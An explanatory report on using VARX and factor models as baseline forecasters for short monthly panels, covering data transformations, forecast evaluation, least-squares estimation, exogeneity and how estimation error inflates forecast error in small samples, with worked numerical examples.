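# VARX and Factor Models as Baselines for Forecasting Short Monthly Panels

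## Short monthly panels and how forecasts of them are scored

A monthly panel is a set of related series observed every month over the same period, such as retail sales in several regions or a country's output, prices, employment and credit. Forecasting a panel means predicting several of those series at once, for the next month or later months. Econometricians usually start with one of two families of linear models. A vector autoregression with exogenous variables (VARX) predicts each series from recent values of every series in the panel, plus outside variables that the model takes as given. A factor model replaces the many series with a few common movements, called factors, estimated from the data. Economists developed both largely on data spanning decades, and both can have many coefficients to estimate. On a short record, simply repeating last month's figure may forecast just as well.

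A short panel here covers roughly 30 to 120 months. Panels of this length are common when a statistical office launches a new survey, a market is only a few years old, or a company introduces a new product. Many emerging economies also have short panels because they began collecting monthly figures late. *Know your time series*, a chapter of an open textbook on demand forecasting, gives 17 months as the bare minimum for fitting a seasonal model to monthly data, with many more needed if the data are noisy.

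Long records can also be interrupted. When McCracken and Ng (2015) built FRED-MD, a large US database, they had to splice old series for orders and inventories onto new ones because the United States had changed its industrial classification in 1992. An oil price series that began in 1946 was also discontinued, and its replacement starts only in 1986. A forecaster who doesn't trust a splice can use only the newer series.

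The running example is a panel of six target series and two exogenous variables over 60 months (N = 6, M = 2, T = 60). The targets could be monthly sales of a young product in six regions, and the exogenous variables an interest rate and a fuel price. The panel has 360 target values and 120 exogenous values, but each calendar month occurs only five times. If a tax change hits all six regions at once, the panel holds something closer to one observation of its effect than six.

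### Stationarity and the usual transformations

A linear model estimates fixed averages and responses from past months and applies them to future ones, so it needs stationary series, meaning ones that behave in much the same way throughout. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. A series with a trend or seasonal pattern is not stationary, but one with irregular cycles can be. For example, the chapter counts as stationary the number of lynx trapped in Canada, which rose and fell dramatically but with no fixed period.

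Most raw economic series are not stationary. Taking logarithms evens out swings that grow with the level of the series. Differencing, which means replacing each value with its change from the month before, removes a drifting level. Economists often do both, because the change in a logarithm is close to percentage growth.

Suppose an index runs 200, 204, 210, 207 over four months. Its log differences, multiplied by 100, are 100 × ln(204/200) = 1.98, then 2.90 and −1.44. These are close to the ordinary percentage changes of 2.00, 2.94 and −1.43, but log differences also add up exactly. These three sum to 3.44, which is 100 × ln(207/200). They are also easy to convert back to index levels. If a model predicts log growth of 1.0 on this scale for the fifth month, its forecast of the index is 207 × e^0.01, or about 209.1.

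Interest rates and unemployment rates often need no such treatment. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2025), a comparison of forecasting methods on US data, uses log differences for employment and industrial production, differences the log of hourly earnings twice, and leaves the unemployment rate as it is. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, report that practitioners disagree about whether to difference prices and wages once or twice, and they ran their own study both ways. OTexts warns that different formal tests can give conflicting answers, and that needless differencing creates patterns that were not in the data. With 60 months, a test has little data to use, so the choice is a matter of judgment.

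Removing seasonality takes more data. Statistical agencies often publish official series already seasonally adjusted, meaning they have estimated and removed the regular calendar pattern. Otherwise, a forecaster can subtract from each value the one twelve months earlier. In the running example, this uses up 12 of the 60 months, and a further monthly difference leaves 47. The forecaster can instead estimate the pattern from five Januaries, five Februaries and so on. With so little data, according to *Know your time series*, the risk of detecting a seasonal pattern that does not exist is much higher than the risk of missing a real one.

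Seasonal adjustment by statistical agencies can distort forecast tests. The usual procedures average over months before and after the one being adjusted, so the adjusted figure for month 40 may already contain information from month 45.

The last common step is to standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The three growth rates above have mean 1.15 and standard deviation 2.29, so they become 0.36, 0.77 and −1.13. Standardising matters most for factor models, because the usual estimation method finds the movements that account for most of the variance in the panel, and a volatile series would otherwise dominate. McCracken and Ng standardise every series before they estimate factors.

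### Origins, windows and horizons

The forecast origin is the last month whose data a forecast may use. The horizon, h, is the number of months from the origin to the target month. A three-month-ahead forecast from month 48 of the running example uses months 1 to 48 and predicts month 51.

To test a method on past data, a forecaster estimates the model using data only up to a forecast origin, such as month 48, records its forecasts, then moves the origin to month 49 and repeats. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) explains that a single origin is not enough because one outlier or level shift in the test months can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. At each new origin, the estimation window can expand, always starting at month 1, or roll, dropping the oldest month as it adds the newest. A rolling window helps if the relationships between the series have changed, but it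 discards data, which is a serious drawback with only 60 months.

The number of test forecasts falls quickly as the horizon grows. With a first origin at month 48, the running example yields 12 one-month-ahead forecasts per series but only one twelve-month-ahead forecast. Starting at month 36 raises these to 24 and 13, but the first models are then fitted to only three years of data.

It is also easy to cheat by accident. *Forecasting and Model Evaluation*, a set of lecture notes, repeats a list by the statistician Chris Chatfield of ways to improve forecasts unfairly. The list includes estimating the model on the test months and, less obviously, choosing among several models by their results on the test months and then reporting those same results. It also includes using the known future values of explanatory variables. This is particularly tempting with a VARX, because the historical file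 contains the interest rate for month 51 even though nobody could have known it at month 48.

For horizons beyond one month there are two ways to proceed, and a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), is enough to show both. It is a regression of a series on its own previous value:

yₜ₊₁ = a + φyₜ + eₜ₊₁

where a and φ are coefficients and e is the part the regression cannot predict. Suppose the estimates are a = 0.5 and φ = 0.4, and growth in the latest month was 2.0. The iterated method applies the equation repeatedly, using each forecast as the input to the next. It gives 0.5 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.30 for next month, then 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.30 = 1.02, then 0.91.

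The direct method runs a separate regression for each horizon, here of yₜ₊₃ on yₜ, and applies it once. If the AR(1) were exactly true and its coefficients known, the direct regression would have intercept 0.78 and slope 0.4³ = 0.064, and would give the same forecast, 0.91. In practice the two methods' forecasts differ because the coefficients are estimates and the model is an approximation.

Iterating a one-month equation uses as much of the data as possible, but if the equation is wrong, the error can carry into every later step. A direct regression is less exposed to this problem but has less data. Sixty months contain 59 pairs of observations one month apart but only 48 pairs twelve months apart, whose spans overlap heavily.

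Marcellino and colleagues compared iterated and direct forecasts on 170 US monthly series from 1959 to 2002, at horizons from 3 to 24 months. Iterated forecasts were usually more accurate, by a modest margin that grew with the horizon. Direct forecasts did better for wages, prices and money, but only when the one-month model had few lags. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, reached the same overall conclusion for single-series models on the same data.

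These samples are not short, though. Marcellino and colleagues required at least 120 months of data before the first forecast of any series. For a panel half that length, *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, an earlier version of the second paper by Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, is more relevant. Its theory and simulations favour iterated forecasts in small samples and at long horizons, but direct forecasts may do better when the model's dynamics are wrong.

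Outside drivers complicate the choice between iterated and direct forecasts. An iterated forecast three months ahead also requires forecasts of the drivers for the months between. A direct regression can use only what the forecaster knows at the origin. Published comparisons sometimes mix the methods. Carriero and colleagues iterate their vector autoregressions but use direct regressions for their factor model, so a gap between the two partly reflects the forecasting method.

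### Scoring a forecast

The usual score is the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE). Take the forecast errors, square them, average the squares, and take the square root:

RMSFE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

The root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) is in the same units as the series, and it means little without a simple benchmark for comparison. Relative RMSFE is the model's RMSFE divided by the benchmark's, so a value below 1 means the model was more accurate.

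Three benchmarks are common. The last-value forecast repeats the latest observation and is the best possible forecast if the series is a random walk, meaning its monthly changes are unpredictable. The seasonal last-value forecast repeats the figure from the same month a year earlier. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook, notes that this is optimal when each value equals the value one seasonal cycle earlier plus random noise. The third is the AR(1), which has only two coefficients to estimate.

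This example covers four months of one-month-ahead growth forecasts, in percent. Growth in month 56 was 0.8, and the AR(1) has a = 0.3 and φ = 0.5 throughout. A last-value forecast of the index itself predicts zero growth every month.

| Month | Actual growth | Model | AR(1) | Last value of index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 58 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 59 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
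| 60 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| RMSFE | | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

The model's errors are 0.4, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.2. Their squares sum to 0.40 and average 0.10, which gives an RMSFE of 0.32. The relative RMSFE is 0.85 against the AR(1) and 0.40 against the last value, so a relative RMSFE means little unless the benchmark is named. Some papers, including McCracken and Ng, report ratios of mean squared errors without taking the square root, which turns the 0.85 into 0.73 and a 15% improvement into 27%.

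Squaring also gives large errors a lot of weight. If the model had predicted 1.2 for month 60 instead of 0.4, its relative RMSFE against the AR(1) would have risen from 0.85 to 1.14. One bad month out of four would have made the model score worse than the AR(1), which is why researchers run significance tests on such comparisons.

The benchmarks are harder to beat than they look. In *A forecast ensemble benchmark* on R-bloggers, a journal editor reports receiving papers every week whose new methods do no better than even the simplest benchmark.

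### Overfitting

Forecasters score models on new months because a good fit to the months used for estimation is weak evidence that a model will forecast well. Adding a predictor to a regression almost always shrinks the errors on those months, even if the predictor has nothing to do with the target. In the running example, the fuel price may have risen by chance four months before each of two dips in one region's sales. A regression that includes the fuel price at that lag will fit this coincidence and carry it into its forecasts. Fitting chance patterns like this one is called overfitting, and it makes the errors on new months larger than the errors on the months used for estimation.

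Even a model with the right predictors has estimation error, the forecast error that comes from estimating its coefficients imprecisely from only sixty months of data. This error grows with more coefficients and fewer months. The textbook section *Forecasting very short time series* warns that, for this reason, any model with more than one or two parameters will forecast such series poorly. *Forecasting*, a very broad review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), makes the milder point that exponential smoothing, which averages past values with declining weights, and other simple approaches are quite robust and less prone to overfitting than complex methods.

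### FRED-MD

Much of the published evidence on VARs and factor models comes from FRED-MD, a free database of US monthly series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. It covers output, employment, housing, prices, interest and exchange rates, credit and the stock market. The number of series varies a little as some are added and others dropped. McCracken and Ng began with 134, and *FRED-QD* (McCracken and Ng, 2021) gives 128. The download page, St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD*, lists monthly files up to June 2026 and archived ones back to August 1999. Because agencies revise their figures, the archived files are useful for finding the numbers a forecaster would have had at the time.

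FRED-MD is a long panel. It starts in January 1959, and most of its series now have more than 800 months of data. Carriero and colleagues estimate their first models on 25 years of data, five times the length of the running example. McCracken and Ng come closer to a short panel, since their earliest forecasts, from January 1970, use about ten years of data.

A researcher can cut FRED-MD down to, say, six series and 60 months, then repeat the experiment on 13 separate five-year periods, which a short panel doesn't allow. But the compilers chose series with long histories and corrected breaks in the data. A new survey in an emerging economy has neither advantage, so results from a trimmed FRED-MD probably make short-panel forecasting look somewhat easier than it is.

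## The VARX model and the case for modelling the series jointly

The past values of one series often help to forecast related series. Suppose sales of a product tend to change direction in a port city a month before they do inland. Last month's sales in the port then help to forecast sales in the inland regions, while a model that uses only each region's own history can't reflect the change until it has reached that region. Outside variables such as fuel prices carry information about all the regions at once. A VARX uses both the past values of all the series and the outside variables.

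Two series can also influence each other. OTexts' *Vector autoregressions*, another chapter of the online textbook, gives an example from Australia during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. The government made cash payments in December 2008, retailers reported strong Christmas sales, and incomes then rose. A regression of spending on income would miss the effect of spending on income. Leaving out a relevant series can make forecasts less accurate. Nicholson, Matteson and Bien (2017), in *VARX-L*, cite two studies in which adding component series improved forecasts of aggregates such as the consumer price index.

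The model is also quick to estimate, because one matrix formula gives all the coefficients, so a forecaster can refit it at every forecast origin. It is easy to check too, since standard tests can show whether one series helps to predict another. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, still consider the VAR the natural starting point for small systems, and they add that its testing tools do not carry over directly to many modern forecasting models. However, OTexts notes that the coefficients are hard to interpret directly, because every variable is assumed to influence every other.

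### Sims's argument for the VAR

Economists took up the VAR after Christopher Sims proposed it as an alternative to the large economic models of the 1970s, some of which had hundreds of equations. Stock and Watson recall in a survey of VARs that none of the usual methods seemed especially trustworthy after the economic chaos of that decade.

Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, objected to how the large models separated causes from effects. To tell supply from demand, for example, a modeller must assume that some variable affects one and not the other. Even Brazilian weather, which affects the coffee harvest, may not meet this condition, because American consumers who read about a frost in Brazil may stockpile coffee before the price rises. The large models relied on many such assumptions, which Sims called "incredible". In one model, built for the Federal Reserve, most equations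 contained no more than six or eight variables, although the model treated over 90 as exogenous.

His alternative was to put every variable in every equation, let the model forecast all of them, and restrict little except the number of lags. He fitted such a system to quarterly data for the United States and West Germany, using six variables including money, output, unemployment and prices. With four lags of each variable, the six equations have 144 coefficients in total, not counting the constants.

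Christiano, an economist who uses the same coffee example to explain Sims's work, writes that Sims thought models built on such assumptions were not useful. In his 1980 paper, however, Sims wrote that the large models did forecast usefully, and that in a model with many coefficients even false restrictions can reduce forecast errors. He also warned that the number of coefficients in an unrestricted system grows with the square of the number of variables, so larger systems would need some further constraint. His argument is therefore strong for describing data without disputed theory, but weaker for forecasting six series from 60 months.

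### The VARX equation

A VARX(p, s) for N target series and M exogenous variables is

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + B₀xₜ + B₁xₜ₋₁ + … + Bₛxₜ₋ₛ + uₜ

where:

- yₜ is the list of N target values in month t, such as sales growth in six regions.
- c is a list of N constants, one for each series.
- A₁ to Aₚ are N × N tables of coefficients. The entry in row 2, column 5 of A₁ is the response of series 2 to a one-unit rise in series 5 a month earlier.
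- xₜ is the list of M exogenous values in month t, and B₀ to Bₛ are N × M tables of the targets' responses to them.
- uₜ is the list of N errors, the part of each target that the equation cannot predict. The errors average zero and are uncorrelated from one month to the next, but errors in the same month can be correlated across series.

Without the exogenous terms this is a VAR(p). Conventions differ on whether those terms include the current month. Nicholson and colleagues start them at lag one, so their model has no B₀. This report follows the SAS manual page *Vector Autoregressive Process with Exogenous Variables*, in which a VARX(1, 0) contains the current month's exogenous values. A model with B₀ needs next month's fuel price to forecast next month's sales.

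### Estimation by least squares

Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. For a VARX(2, 1) in the running example, the forecaster first arranges the data in rows, one for each month. The first usable month is month 3, because the model needs two earlier months. Its row contains a 1 for the constant, the six targets from month 2, the six from month 1, the two exogenous variables for month 3 and the same two for month 2. That makes 17 columns, and months 3 to 60 give 58 rows. Call this 58 × 17 table Z, and let Y be the 58 × 6 table of target values for the same months. The estimates are then

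Ĉ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀY

where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. Each column of Ĉ contains the 17 coefficients for one target and depends only on that target's column of Y. Six separate regressions therefore give exactly the same numbers.

It may seem wasteful to ignore the correlation between the regions' errors, since a bad month in one region might reveal something about the others. The correlation would help if the equations had different predictors. When all the predictors are the same, it adds nothing. Least squares leaves each region's residuals (its errors on the months used for estimation) uncorrelated with every predictor in that region's equation. These are also the predictors in every other equation, so the residuals contain nothing that could correct another region's coefficients. In the algebra, the estimator that takes account of the error covariance Σ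 is

(Σ⁻¹ ⊗ ZᵀZ)⁻¹(Σ⁻¹ ⊗ Zᵀ) = I ⊗ (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ

applied to the six columns of Y stacked into one. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the first matrix multiplies the whole second matrix, and I is the identity matrix. Σ cancels, which leaves ordinary least squares for each equation. If the forecaster drops the fuel price from one region's equation, the cancellation fails, and estimating the equations together can be more accurate.

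The error covariance is still useful after estimation. The forecaster estimates it by multiplying the residuals together and dividing by the rows left over after the coefficients:

Σ̂ = ÛᵀÛ / (58 − 17)

where Û is the 58 × 6 table of residuals. This gives 21 distinct numbers, six variances and 15 covariances, which matter for any forecast that combines series. Suppose each region's forecast error has a standard deviation of 2 units and every pair of regions has a correlation of 0.5. The error in the six-region total then has a standard deviation of about 9.2. Treating the regions as independent would give 4.9 and make the forecast look almost twice as precise as it is.

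The covariance also helps when regions report at different times. If one region reports early and its sales are 2 units above forecast, the same correlation raises the forecast for each other region by 1 unit. Six separate single-series models have no built-in way to make this adjustment.

A fitted model should also be stable, meaning that the effect of a shock dies out. Coefficients below 1 do not guarantee this. Take two regions, each with a coefficient of 0.6 on its own last value and 0.5 on the other's. If both grow by 1 above average this month, the model forecasts 1.1 next month, then 1.21, and so on without limit. For a model with one lag, stability requires every eigenvalue of A₁ to be below 1 in absolute value. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix stretches some combination of the series, and here the largest is 1.1. For p lags, the condition is that every root z of

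det(I − A₁z − … − Aₚzᵖ) = 0

lies outside the unit circle, that is, has an absolute value above 1. Forecasters should check this in short samples, because an unstable estimate may do little harm one month ahead and a lot of harm at twelve.

### Counting the coefficients

Each equation has one constant, N coefficients for each lag of the targets, and M coefficients for the current month and for each lag of the exogenous variables. Each equation therefore has 1 + Np + M(s + 1) parameters. The table gives the counts for the running example with s = 1.

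| Lags of the targets (p) | Coefficients per equation | Coefficients in all six equations | Usable months | Usable months minus coefficients per equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 66 | 59 | 48 |
| 2 | 17 | 102 | 58 | 41 |
| 6 | 41 | 246 | 54 | 13 |
| 12 | 77 | 462 | 48 | −29 |

Each extra lag adds six coefficients to every equation and removes a month of data. A forecaster might want twelve lags to capture seasonal patterns, but each equation would then have 77 coefficients and only 48 observations. Infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit those months perfectly, so least squares would have no unique solution. The longest model with a unique solution has seven lags, with 47 coefficients and 53 observations per equation. Forecasts get worse long before that limit because the coefficients are imprecise. Nicholson and colleagues report that most applications of the unrestricted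 VAR use no more than six series, and their remedy is to penalise large coefficients.

They also point out that a VARX has fewer coefficients than a VAR that models the outside variables too. This is only because the VARX has fewer equations. A VAR(2) for all eight variables has 17 coefficients in each of eight equations, or 136 in all, while the VARX(2, 1) has 17 in each of six, or 102. Treating the outside variables as exogenous therefore does not make the targets' coefficients any easier to estimate.

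### What "exogenous" must mean

In *Exogeneity*, Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979) call a variable exogenous for a given purpose if an analyst can take it as given without losing relevant information. A variable may be safe to take as given when estimating coefficients but not when forecasting several months ahead. For forecasting, the targets' past values must also not help to predict the variable, a stronger condition called strong exogeneity.

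In the running example, the world fuel price very probably meets this condition, since sales of one product in six regions do not move the oil market. So does the interest rate. But if the six targets were a country's output, employment and prices, the central bank would set the rate in response to them. Suppose it cuts the rate by 0.25 points after a one-point fall in growth, and each point on the rate lowers the next month's growth by 0.8 points. A forecast that keeps the rate unchanged would then be 0.2 points too low. If the bank reacts within the same month, B₀ also mixes the effect of the rate on the economy with the effect of the economy on the rate.

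Sims made the same complaint about the large models. He thought they treated many variables as exogenous by default, including the Federal Reserve's discount rate and federal spending, both of which respond to the economy. In his own system, he tested whether wages and prices could be modelled alone, with everything else taken as exogenous, and decisively rejected that hypothesis. A VARX makes a similar assumption about its outside variables, and that assumption needs the same kind of test.

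The usual check is a Granger test of whether one series' past values improve forecasts of another. In a linear model, this means testing whether a group of coefficients is zero. In the running example, the forecaster regresses the interest rate on two lags of all eight variables and tests whether the 12 coefficients on the targets are all zero. With 17 coefficients and 58 months, the test can easily miss moderate feedback, so the forecaster has to rely heavily on economic reasoning.

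Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, argued that tests of this kind should rely mainly on forecasts of periods not used for estimation. They could not reject the hypothesis that advertising has no effect on total consumption, but they found some evidence that consumption drives advertising. Similarly, if a company's managers set its advertising budget by looking at recent sales, the budget may not be a truly exogenous predictor of sales.

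When a variable fails the test, the forecaster can make it a target. In the VARX(2, 1), making the interest rate a seventh target keeps the number of coefficients per equation at 17, because two lags of the rate replace its current value and one lag. But the change adds a seventh equation, and the model no longer includes the rate's same-month effect.

### Where the future values come from

Forecasters have three ways to supply the future values of the exogenous variables.

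Some variables have future values that are known in advance, so they add no forecast error of their own. *Forecasting with regression*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the OTexts textbook, lists time trends and calendar variables such as public holidays. Other examples are a tax change that the government has already announced and an advertising budget that is fixed for the next quarter.

Most economic variables are not known in advance, so a model that uses them as outside variables needs separate forecasts of them, perhaps from an AR(1), a futures price or a published forecast. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, call this forecasting "off-line" and give commodity prices, exchange rates and the output of trading partners as examples. Putting these forecasts into the model gives an unconditional forecast of the targets, one that does not assume a particular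 path for the outside variables.

The forecaster can also assume a path, such as a 3% rise in fuel prices next month, and forecast what would follow. This is called a conditional forecast, or scenario. Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, note that people compare scenarios to plan responses in fields from macroeconomics to epidemiology and climate science. In a linear VARX, the constants and the latest data cancel when one scenario is subtracted from another, so the difference depends only on the assumed paths and the A and B coefficients. The comparison assumes that those coefficients stay the same under the assumed paths. Sims, discussing an argument by the economist Robert Lucas, accepted that a change in policy rules can alter people's expectations and therefore the coefficients. A scenario with interest rates far above any in the 60 months of data is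 therefore much less reliable than one with rates inside the observed range.

Forecasters can test a VARX on past data twice, once with the actual values of the outside variables and once with the values they would have forecast at the time. Only the second run is a fair test of the model's accuracy, but according to *Forecasting with regression*, comparing the two shows whether errors come from the model or from poor forecasts of its predictors.

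### A two-step forecast by hand

Take a VARX(1, 0) for monthly sales growth in two regions, North and South, with growth in the fuel price as the exogenous variable. All figures are percentages, and the estimated equations are:

Northₜ = 0.5 + 0.5 Northₜ₋₁ + 0.2 Southₜ₋₁ − 0.1 Fuelₜ

Southₜ = 0.4 + 0.1 Northₜ₋₁ + 0.4 Southₜ₋₁ − 0.2 Fuelₜ

The eigenvalues of the lag coefficients are 0.6 and 0.3, so the model is stable. In month 60, sales grew by 2.0 in North and 1.0 in South. In a separate forecast, fuel price growth is 3.0 in month 61 and 1.0 in month 62.

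For month 61:

- North: 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.40
- South: 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.40

For month 62, these forecasts take the place of the unknown sales figures:

- North: 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.40 + 0.2 × 0.40 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.18
- South: 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.40 + 0.4 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.50

Suppose fuel prices rise by 5.0 in month 61 and 3.0 in month 62, so the fuel forecast was 2 points too low both times. With the correct fuel figures, the model would have forecast 1.20 for North and 0.00 for South in month 61, which is 0.20 and 0.40 lower. In month 62, the second fuel error makes the sales forecasts too high by the same amounts, and the first adds another 0.18 in each region through lagged sales (for North, 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40). The month-62 forecasts were therefore too high by 0.38 in North and 0.58 in South. If the fuel forecast stayed 2 points too low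 every month, the sales forecast errors would level off at about 0.71 in North and 0.79 in South.

Even a driver that matters may therefore add little to a forecast. Suppose fuel price growth has a standard deviation of 3, its effect on South's sales is −0.2, and South's remaining errors have a variance of 1. If lagged sales pick up none of the fuel effect, omitting fuel gives an error variance of 1 + 0.04 × 9 = 1.36, or an RMSFE of 1.17. Knowing fuel price growth exactly lowers the RMSFE to 1.00, a 14% improvement. If the fuel forecast has an RMSFE of 2.5, the variance is 1 + 0.04 × 6.25 = 1.25 and the improvement is only 4%. The error from estimating the extra coefficients on 60 months of data could easily cancel that gain.

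Hendry and Mizon analyse the same question when averages shift. If only a driver's average changes, including a forecast of the driver reduces the bias in the target's forecast only if the driver's forecast is closer to the new average than the old average is. For example, if average fuel price growth moves from 1 to 3, a forecast of 2 reduces the bias and a forecast of 6 increases it. If the driver's average has not shifted, including a forecast of the driver does not reduce the bias compared with omitting it, but may still reduce the variance.

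They also show that perfect knowledge of the driver does not protect a forecast when the targets' own dynamics change. In one simulation, each of two series has a coefficient of 0.5 on its own past and 1 on a driver that averages 5, so each series averages 10. After 100 observations, the first series' coefficient on its own past rises to 0.75, which moves its average towards 20. The forecasts then fail badly, and those that use the driver's true future values are about as bad as those that omit the driver. When the driver averages zero, the same change causes no visible failure. Sales forecasts can therefore be wrong for reasons unrelated to fuel, even when the fuel price forecast is good.

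### Trending series

If the series have no trend, a forecaster can fit the VARX to them directly, which economists call a model in levels. Trending series are usually differenced first, but this can discard useful information when they move together in the long run. For example, the prices of the same product in two regions may both drift upwards, but the gap between them cannot grow for ever, because buyers and traders would switch to the cheaper region. Such series are cointegrated, meaning that each one is non-stationary but some combination of them is stationary.

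The link between levels and differences follows from a VAR with one lag. Subtracting yₜ₋₁ from both sides of yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + uₜ gives

Δyₜ = c + Πyₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where Π = A₁ − I

and Δ means the change from the month before. If Π is zero, last month's levels say nothing about this month's changes, and a model in differences is correct. If the series are cointegrated, Π splits into two smaller tables, Π = αβᵀ. The columns of β define the stationary combinations, and α gives the speed at which each series moves back when a combination is away from its normal value. This is the error-correction form. With more lags, past changes enter the equation as well.

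Suppose the gap between two regions' log prices, multiplied by 100, is 5 above normal, and α is −0.2 for the more expensive region and 0.1 for the cheaper one. The model then subtracts 1.0 from the more expensive region's forecast growth and adds 0.5 to the cheaper region's, which reduces the excess from 5 to 3.5. A model in differences leaves out this adjustment, but Chen and Wang note that it may still forecast short-run movements well.

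In the running example, a model in levels estimates all 36 entries of Π freely, while a model with one long-run relationship has only 11 free parameters in Π. But the forecaster first has to decide how many such relationships exist, and 60 months may contain only a few episodes in which the series drifted apart and came back together.

Differencing also helps after a sudden shift, as the formulas in Hendry and Mizon's paper show. Suppose a series has a coefficient of 0.4 on its own past and its average jumps from 0 to 5 in month 61. Its expected value is 3.0 in month 61 and 4.2 in month 62. At the end of month 61, a model that still uses the old average would forecast 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2 for month 62, which is 3.0 too low. A no-change forecast of 3.0 is 1.2 too low. Because a short panel has so few months for estimating long-run relationships, a model in differences is the safer default for trending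 series, unless we have a strong reason from outside the data to expect the series to stay together, as with one product sold in neighbouring regions.

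## How forecast errors grow when the months are few

The main objection to an unrestricted VARX is that a short record has too few months to estimate its coefficients well. The VARX(2, 1) in the running example has 17 coefficients per equation, estimated from 58 usable months. With so few months, estimation error can increase forecast error by more than the extra predictors reduce it.

### Why the fit improves while the forecasts get worse

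Even a useless predictor improves the fit, because least squares can set its coefficient to zero and leave the residuals unchanged. It gives the coefficient another value only if that reduces the sum of squared residuals.

*A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) gives the expected errors for a regression with n rows of data, k coefficients including the constant, and error variance σ². The mean squared residual averages σ²(n − k)/n, and the squared error on new data averages roughly σ²(n + k)/n. For the VARX(2, 1), these are 0.71σ² and 1.29σ². Each useless predictor lowers the average error on the fitted months by σ²/n and raises the average error on new months by about the same amount.

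A useful predictor also lowers σ². As a forecaster adds predictors in order of usefulness, the expected forecast error therefore falls at first, while the reduction in σ² from each one outweighs the estimation error it adds, and then rises.

### The error-inflation formula

The (n + k)/n rule is an approximation for long samples. An exact result exists for regressions whose predictors are independent draws from a normal distribution. Sawyer (1982), in *Sample Size and the Accuracy of Predictions Made from Multiple Regression Equations*, worked out how the size of the sample affects prediction error in this case. Sawyer (1984), in *Determining Minimum Sample Sizes for Multiple Regression Grade Prediction Equations for Colleges*, applied the result to predicting students' grades. With K predictors besides the constant, it is

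expected squared forecast error = σ² × (n + 1)(n − 2) / (n(n − K − 2))

In a regression with n rows, d predictors and no constant, the estimated coefficients scatter around the true ones with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, given the table of predictors X. For normal predictors, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is the inverse of the predictors' covariance matrix divided by n − d − 1. A new row of predictors comes from the same distribution, so its covariance cancels that inverse, and estimation adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the squared error. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) sets out this proof, and Leeb (2008), in *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction*, gives the same total as σ²(n − 1)/(n − 1 − d). Estimating a constant uses up one row, so n − 1 replaces n, and uncertainty about the average multiplies the total by 1 + 1/n, which gives Sawyer's formula.

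Time-series textbooks often use the large-sample approximation 1 + (K + 1)/n, which is the (n + k)/n rule again. It assumes the predictors vary as much in the sample as they do in the long run. In a short sample with many predictors, some combination of them will by chance barely vary, such as the difference between two regions that happened to move together for five years. The effect of that combination is then estimated very imprecisely, and the forecast gets worse when the two regions stop moving together. The table compares the two multipliers of σ² for the running example.

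| Model | Rows (n) | Predictors (K) | Sawyer's formula | Large-sample approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) on own lag | 59 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| VARX(1, 1) | 59 | 10 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| VARX(2, 1) | 58 | 16 | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| VARX(4, 1) | 56 | 28 | 2.11 | 1.52 |
| VARX(6, 1) | 54 | 40 | 4.41 | 1.76 |

With six lags, the approximation greatly understates how much forecast errors grow. The residuals are even more misleading because their squares average 0.24σ² on the fitted months, while squared errors on new months would be about 18 times as large.

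Sawyer's report also describes a check on real data. Equations that predicted college grades from eight test scores and school grades were fitted to random subsamples of students and tested on students who enrolled two years later. The mean absolute error was 0.53 grade points with all the records, 0.57 with 50 students and 0.65 with 25. The formula would predict about 0.59 and 0.67 for the two subsamples, close to the actual errors. Sawyer's rule of thumb for keeping the root mean squared error within 10% of its ideal value is 5.8K + 6.8 rows, which is about 100 months for the VARX(2, 1).

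The formula is only a guide for autoregressions because months, unlike students, are not independent draws. This month's target becomes next month's predictor, so the rows depend on one another and on past errors. Extreme months are also more common in economic data than under a normal distribution.

By the formula, forecast error falls and then rises as predictors are added. Suppose a target has variance 1, one predictor explains 20% of it, another explains 5%, and the rest explain nothing. With 58 rows, the expected squared error is 1.02 for forecasting the average, 0.83 with the best predictor, and 0.79 with both useful ones. Adding eight useless predictors to those two raises it to 0.93, and adding eighteen raises it to 1.19, which is worse than using no predictors. The mean squared residual on the 58 rows falls throughout, from 0.98 to 0.48.

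### What the other series must contribute

The AR(1) has a multiplier of 1.04 and the VARX(2, 1) has 1.42. To forecast as well as the AR(1), the VARX must have an error variance at most 1.035/1.424 = 0.73 times the AR(1)'s, so the other regions and the outside drivers must explain about 27% of the variance that the AR(1) leaves unexplained. The figure is 16% for a VARX(1, 1) and 77% for a VARX(6, 1).

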